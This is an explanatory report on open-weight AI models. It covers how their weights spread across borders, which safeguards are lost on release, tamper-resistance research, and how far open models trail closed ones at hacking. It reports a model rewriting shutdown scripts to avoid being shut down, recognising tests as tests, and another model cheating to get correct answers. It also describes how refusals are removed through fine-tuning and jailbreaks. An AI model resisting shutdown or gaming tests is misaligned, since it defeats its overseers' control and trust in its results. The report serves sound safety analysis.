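# Open-weight AI models across borders: safety effects, international talks and precedents from other dual-use technologies

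## What is an open-weight model, and how does it cross borders?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are published so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. Most of the debate about such models concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Most of the strongest open-weight language models now come from Chinese companies. The files cross borders like any other download, so a company's decision to release a model under one country's law can affect people in other countries.

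As Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model predicts text well. The weights then contain what the model has learned. The model's architecture is the plan for combining the weights with a user's input to produce an answer. Together, the weights and architecture are enough to run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

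With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can record these requests, refuse them, or close a user's account. These controls run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model does not include them.

Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and a ministry might fine-tune one on a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training from scratch. People also compress models to fit on cheaper machines by storing each weight with fewer digits. Anyone may then publish the altered version, called a derivative.

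Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is imprecise. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to study and rebuild it. Weights are the product of training, and most developers who publish them withhold the training data and much of the code used to produce them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download under varying licences; releases that include training data and code are uncommon. The looser term remains in use, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) applied it to the model Kimi K3 on 18 July 2026, nine days before anyone could download the weights.

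### The path of one model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in some accounts). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presented it as the largest open model yet. At launch, customers could use it through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

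For those eleven days K3 worked like a closed model. Requests went through Moonshot's own services, where the company could monitor them and limit access. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Krywko reports. The Chinese government could question Moonshot, which was within its jurisdiction. Foreign governments could try the service like any other customer and read what Moonshot had published about it.

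They also knew the date, because Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, put up a public countdown, *Upcoming release* (2026), with a button for an email alert. During the wait, senior American officials publicly criticized Moonshot. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions, and on 22 July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on the outputs of a model made by the American developer Anthropic. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). The upload went ahead on schedule.

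On 27 July the weights appeared on Hugging Face as 1.56 terabytes of files (Willison, 2026). Moonshot stores each of the 2.8 trillion weights in four bits, or half a byte, which comes to 1.4 terabytes before any overhead. An ordinary external hard drive can hold the files, but Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. Few individuals or companies own such a cluster.

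Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 does little to restrict downloads. It lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model without paying a fee, provided they keep the copyright notice and obey applicable law. Two further conditions apply to large businesses, except when they use the model only internally. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

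At this point the developer can no longer see most of what happens to the model. Hugging Face can count requests for the files, but it cannot track a copy on a private server. Anyone who has downloaded a weight file can copy it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Moonshot can publish a better version or take the page down, but this does not affect existing copies. A government sees private use only if it has some other reason to look inside the organisation.

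Most people who want K3 will rent it because of the hardware it needs, and renting restores some visibility, though to different parties. On the day of the upload, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to whichever firm hosts the model they choose. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that by 30 July customers of Microsoft's cloud could reach K3 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Fireworks supplies the computing, and Microsoft handles identity and billing. These firms can know who their customers are, and American authorities can question them. Moonshot need not see the requests. NVIDIA (2026), the American chip maker, began offering K3 on its own site on 20 August, under its own terms of use.

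The licence gives Moonshot a way to identify and charge its biggest hosts. In late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, seeking up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Money Network. The licence doesn't help Moonshot identify smaller hosts or those that ignore its terms.

Outsiders can see that a model has been modified only if the person who modified it publishes the result. Someone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can name the parent model in a tag, and researchers count derivatives from those tags. A fine-tuned version that stays inside a company does not appear in these counts. People using a product built on such a version may not learn which model it came from either, because the naming rule in K3's licence applies only above the thresholds, and the MIT licence, a standard software licence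 under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, has no such rule.

### Who publishes weights

The best-known Chinese publishers are Alibaba, with its Qwen models; DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025; Moonshot, with Kimi; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), with GLM; and MiniMax. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including large technology companies such as Tencent and Baidu.

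Their releases vary widely in size. In August 2026 Willison listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.7 trillion parameters, GLM-5.2 at 753 billion and Qwen 3.8 27B at 27 billion. Qwen 3.8 27B is about a hundredth the size of K3. Stored at four bits per weight, it would take up roughly 14 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle. The need for a data centre, which slows the spread of K3, therefore hardly applies to the Qwen model.

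Outside China, Meta did much to popularise the practice with its Llama models from 2023. Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron) and the French company Mistral also publish open-weight models. The American start-up Thinking Machines released one called Inkling on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot's announcement. But OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their most capable systems, and Anthropic doesn't release those of its Claude models. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of K3, which it called its most capable model.

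### How widely people use them

K3's path shows why nobody has a complete count of where open-weight models run. Researchers rely on proxies, mainly downloads from Hugging Face.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models and assigns each to the country where its developer is headquartered. It counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models between November 2023 and March 2026, compared with 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones. The Chinese total did not pass the American total until late July 2025. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million downloads, nearly twice Llama's 476 million.

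These figures show where models come from, not where the people downloading them live. They are also a rough measure of use. Any request to the server that holds a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees counts only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. China's lead is thus mostly in small models that are cheap to run, and it is a poor guide to how many people use a large model like K3.

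Other counts differ because they cover other models and periods. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used Hugging Face's complete download history, made an often-quoted comparison that put Chinese developers at 17.1% of downloads and American ones at 15.8% for the year to August 2025. By spring 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41%. In August 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported a much larger number, more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months. That would be about 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February, and the article does not make clear who did the counting. The direction is therefore more reliable than the figure.

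Derivatives are a better sign that people are building on a model, though many are just compressed copies. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models on its site, with 180 to 210 new Qwen repositories appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, roughly in line with that daily rate, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 is a wider count, and CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, lists it separately from the Hugging Face number.

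Data on actual use show the same pattern. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that among scientific papers from 2026 that used a single family of language models, 44.0% used an open-weight family and 22.0% used Qwen, while Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%. 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July 2026 were all Chinese. It also reported that open models received nearly a third of the AI requests that Vercel, an American web-hosting company, handled in June. Both platforms serve developers who can easily switch models to save money, so neither is representative of business as a whole.

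In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs attributed the models' appeal to low cost, easy customisation and good performance, and warned that removing them later would take years.

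Governments build on these models too. Singapore's SEA-LION, a national family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has included a version built on Qwen since late 2025, alongside versions built on American models. Sharma reads this mixing, which is common among the region's flagship models, as a deliberate hedge against depending on either China or the United States. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

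Singapore had no part in Alibaba's decision to publish Qwen. The United States objected to K3 before its release, but eleven days after the announcement, American companies, among others, could download it. An open-weight model can do good or harm wherever people run it, but only its developer and the government that developer answers to can permit or prevent its publication. What say, if any, should other countries have in that decision, and how could they exercise it?

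## Which safeguards are lost when weights are published, and which remain?

Developers have two kinds of safeguard against misuse. Service-side safeguards, such as filters and account bans, run on the provider's servers. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the service-side safeguards and can try to remove the built-in ones.

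### Safeguards that stay on the server

A provider can monitor a closed service for patterns of abuse. When people run copies of a model elsewhere, its developer cannot detect abuse or trace misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

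Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes disabling them as trivial. Published filters still help a company that wants to keep its own chatbot from giving dangerous answers, but they don't stop someone who runs the model to get those answers.

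Identity checks and account bans work only if users have to come back to the provider. A closed service can check customers' identities before giving them access to a sensitive feature, and it can cut them off later. A download site could also ask for identification, but anyone who passes the check can share the files. People can then run the model on their own machines without an account, so the developer cannot ban them. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcement is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

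Developers of closed models can also repair their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but each user has to choose to install it, and people who exploit flaws in the original have no reason to.

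Withdrawing published weights leaves existing copies untouched, so a company cannot reverse their release, though it can publish a closed model's weights at any later date. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set a lower danger threshold for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a service. A capability that is tolerable behind filters and account checks may be too dangerous to publish.

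### Refusal training travels with the weights

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove this wrapper.

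Once one person removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it without knowing how it was made. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that thousands of "uncensored" models are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

People also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues warn that when a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, the model may start answering requests it used to decline, and the company may not notice because standard tests often miss the change.

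Users can also get past a closed model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the model into complying. A provider can watch for jailbreaks and add filters against them on a closed model, but not on a private copy of an open-weight model.

### What the filters add: Concordia's test of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives some idea of how much protection the filters provide. The November test, commissioned by DeepSeek, assessed the August version of the company's flagship open-weight model with and without guardrails. It covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

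In the most widely reported result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia also attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. Under these attacks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

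The shutdown figures need some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the benchmark as a test, so it might behave differently in real use. The model also showed limited ability to copy itself or to act covertly over long periods. The 40% figure is therefore evidence of a worrying tendency, but much weaker evidence that the model could escape anyone's control today. A separate Chinese safety group had also reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down (AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

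DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee agreed in advance for the assessment, but had no power to change the findings. Concordia tested the model through an API and did not retrain it, so its results without guardrails roughly describe the model as downloaded. A deliberately altered copy could behave worse. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August version was much safer than the April one, but that skilled attackers can get around the safeguards behind that improvement. The American research group FAR.AI had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

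### Making the weights themselves safer

Users can decline fixes issued after release, so developers have to do most of their safety work beforehand. One approach is to train a finished model further so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning, a property called tamper resistance. Researchers measure it by how much training an attacker needs to remove the safeguards, counted in steps (single adjustments of the weights) or tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

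Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly. Papers that propose them often report that they withstand thousands of training examples. But when other researchers attack them, the best last for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the sturdier ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained some on the full collection of text and others on text without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small AI classifier reviewed some of them so that harmless ones could stay. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of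 the documents in the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then tested the models on questions about harmless biology related to bioweapons. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on these questions but did as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other defences.

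O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 training steps is a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless research dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge should be harder to collect. Nobody has established how much of an obstacle this is in practice.

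Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. A model can use information in its prompt even if it was never trained on it, so a search tool can supply what the developer left out. The researchers note that someone with such a tool could also read the material without a model. A different defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped against supplied passages, but no defence withstood these and fine-tuning together. Filtering seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Hacking is a hard case because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

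OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset. Readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data unless the developer gives details.

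### What the 2026 studies change

The most encouraging newer result comes from combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

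In the largest model tested, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker could undo filtering alone with 0.10 million tokens of further training. A common method of removing knowledge after training took 0.15 million tokens to undo, and suppression during training took 2.09 million, over 20 times as many as filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from only threefold in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly 20 billion used in the model's original training.

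These numbers look far worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model answers questions correctly, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Two studies from October 2026 are less encouraging about filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Filtering made a model with 3 billion parameters clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins. After the researchers trained it on the withheld data, they could no longer measure a gap, so for this kind of model the protection depends on attackers not having the data.

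*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges how people read the earlier experiment. It argues mathematically that complete filtering guarantees a model learned nothing from the excluded documents, but does not determine how quickly the model could learn from them later. To illustrate this, the researchers rearranged some internal numbers of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its answers. Under their attack, it then recovered more slowly than the filtered model. Slow recovery in one kind of attack therefore does not prove that the knowledge is missing. The finding covers particular runs with a limited training budget and does not show that filtering is useless.

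All of these experiments used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. Data filtering is the best built-in safeguard available, and it makes misuse harder for people who lack both the data and the skill to use it, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a determined, well-funded group.

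### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can alter the model as an attacker would and see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. For this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained a copy to comply with harmful requests, and it refused almost none of them but kept its general abilities.

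The team then trained two copies to be as capable as possible, one in biology and the other in hacking. The biology copy trained with a web browser, and the hacking copy trained on 264 puzzles in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden code. The team compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

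The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The hacking copy barely improved and stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, which are closer to real attacks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither copy reached "High" in its field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

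This is much better evidence than the usual measure, an unmodified model's refusal rate, but it has clear limits. The training sets were small and the tools simple, and the team did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The study estimated what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, but copies of gpt-oss will still exist when better methods are available.

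Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers judge each release only by how much more dangerous it is than existing models, a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 that requires tests without service-side safeguards before it publishes weights. But testing a model with its filters off is less demanding than testing it after retraining it to do harm.

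Researchers have no agreed way to test whether safeguards withstand tampering. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set and tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models among the main gaps in the evidence.

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, a step it can't reverse. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging a release this way gives a developer time to find problems while it can still change the model or stop, but that protection ends once the weights are published.

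### What still restrains users

The limits that remain after release are mostly outside the developer's control. For the largest models, the most obvious is hardware. Running Kimi K3 takes a cluster that few people own, and fine-tuning a model that size also takes substantial computing power. Tse and colleagues therefore expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse frontier open-weight models.

Hardware costs slow misuse of the newest and largest models, but probably only for some years in each case. They hardly limit misuse of models small enough for a home computer, and those models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace. People can also rent accelerators by the hour, so a group that could never afford to buy a cluster may be able to rent one for a weekend. Hardware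 costs do more to prevent mass misuse than to stop a single well-funded project.

Skill is a weaker barrier. Retraining a very large model well takes a professional team, and extending its abilities in a dangerous field also takes specialist data. But once such a team publishes its altered version, users need only enough skill to download and run it. Within days of a model's release, people can therefore get a version without refusals even if they couldn't have removed them themselves. The physical steps of an attack, such as growing a pathogen in a laboratory, stay difficult for longer because a download does not provide equipment or experience.

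Most people will use a model as large as K3 through a hosting company. The host can restore nearly all the safeguards lost when the weights were published, including filters, monitoring, identity checks and bans. The security company AppSOC tested DeepSeek's R1 model on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that Azure's filters cut the failure rate under jailbreaks from 37.6% to 5%, although failure rates in other critical areas stayed very high. These figures are only a rough guide, because AppSOC ran the test with its own commercial product and R1 is now an old model.

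These protections last only as long as the customer stays with a host that applies them. A user blocked by one host can try another, or rent servers and load the weights there. Casper and colleagues note that sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove dangerous versions but struggle to identify them reliably among so many uploads. Hosts and download sites can keep casual users away from the worst versions, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it, but they cannot stop someone who already has a copy and a machine to run it on.

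## How far do open-weight models trail the closed frontier?

How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on what the published models can do. The strongest models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later, a delay called the capability lag.

Testers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a given open one, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index of AI ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. A lag in months does not show how many points separate an open model from the best closed model of the day. In June, that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5,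 which scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

### AISI's study of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, released in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the gap more fully, but only for hacking. The institute is a government body that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two open-weight models most likely to have been in the lead when they came out.

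The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or breaking into a web application. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for about one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

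The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a frontier model in hacking.

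AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier estimate, based on unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was 6 to 10 months.

AISI is less confident in the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The security-testing company Irregular saw a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where GLM-5.2 was strongest on bounded technical tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, suspects that open-weight models can look strong on tests but adapt less well to unfamiliar problems. AISI's data neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

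The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

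The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that its results covered only hacking ability and could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models had just made.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

That jump came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, which no earlier model had done even once, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview.

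In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a way to use the flaw in an attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached this level on an average of 20 of the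 41 flaws, and K3 did not reach it on any.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so these averages are a rough guide. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

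The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so those models give ordinary customers less help than they gave the testers.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

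AISI's study found that open-weight models are a few months behind, while K3, a stronger open-weight model, got less than half the leading models' score in the joint assessment. These findings are compatible. AISI looked for an older model of equal ability, and the one it found for GLM-5.2 was from February, before the April jump. The joint assessment compared K3 with the best models of July, after the jump, and did not estimate a lag in months.

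When a closed model leaps ahead, every open-weight model immediately falls further behind in points. The lag in months grows only later, and only if open-weight developers take longer than usual to catch up. The leap was also largest in exploit-building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The Decoder suggests another possible reason for K3's weak exploit scores. If Moonshot trained K3 on Anthropic's outputs, as American officials allege, those outputs would have contained little hacking because Anthropic's filters block it.

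Some users of these models objected that the tests fail to draw out everything the models can do. K3 uses many tokens to reach an answer, so the 100-million-token limit may have cut it off early. GLM-5.2 gets worse in very long sessions, and one user who had tested it on security research rated it above Opus 4.6. AISI partly agrees, writing in its July study that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them.

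But token limits hold back closed models too. In AISI's tests on the same network, Mythos Preview and older models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. Equal token limits are therefore a fair way to compare ability, though an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. At AISI's prices, $85 buys 100 million tokens from Opus 4.6, about 185 million from GLM-5.2 and roughly 7 billion from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra tokens help little if the model is stuck, and the study does not show whether GLM-5.2 would have got past step 11 with more.

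Test results can also overstate how capable open-weight models are, since questions from public benchmarks can end up in training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that no developer could have trained on.

### Measurements since July

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that all the improvement came from further training of the existing base model and that scores on exploit-building more than doubled. It also wrote that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. An open-weight developer can therefore close part of the gap quickly, without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

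In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both models on ExploitBench.

Outside testers disagreed about how close GLM-5.3 had come to the closed frontier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, which, counted back from August, is level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both results can be true, because a model may have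 the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but use it less well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke the instructions in separate tests, and a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill if the model cheated to get it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer evidence on whether open-weight models have matched the April jump. Moonshot released it as a service in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was the first with open weights to match Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. It trailed Mythos 5 by four months as a service and by five months as open weights.

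*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 fell just short. These are too few successes to show which model is better. Each success by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model never refused a request. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the small network had real-time antivirus on every machine but no human defenders.

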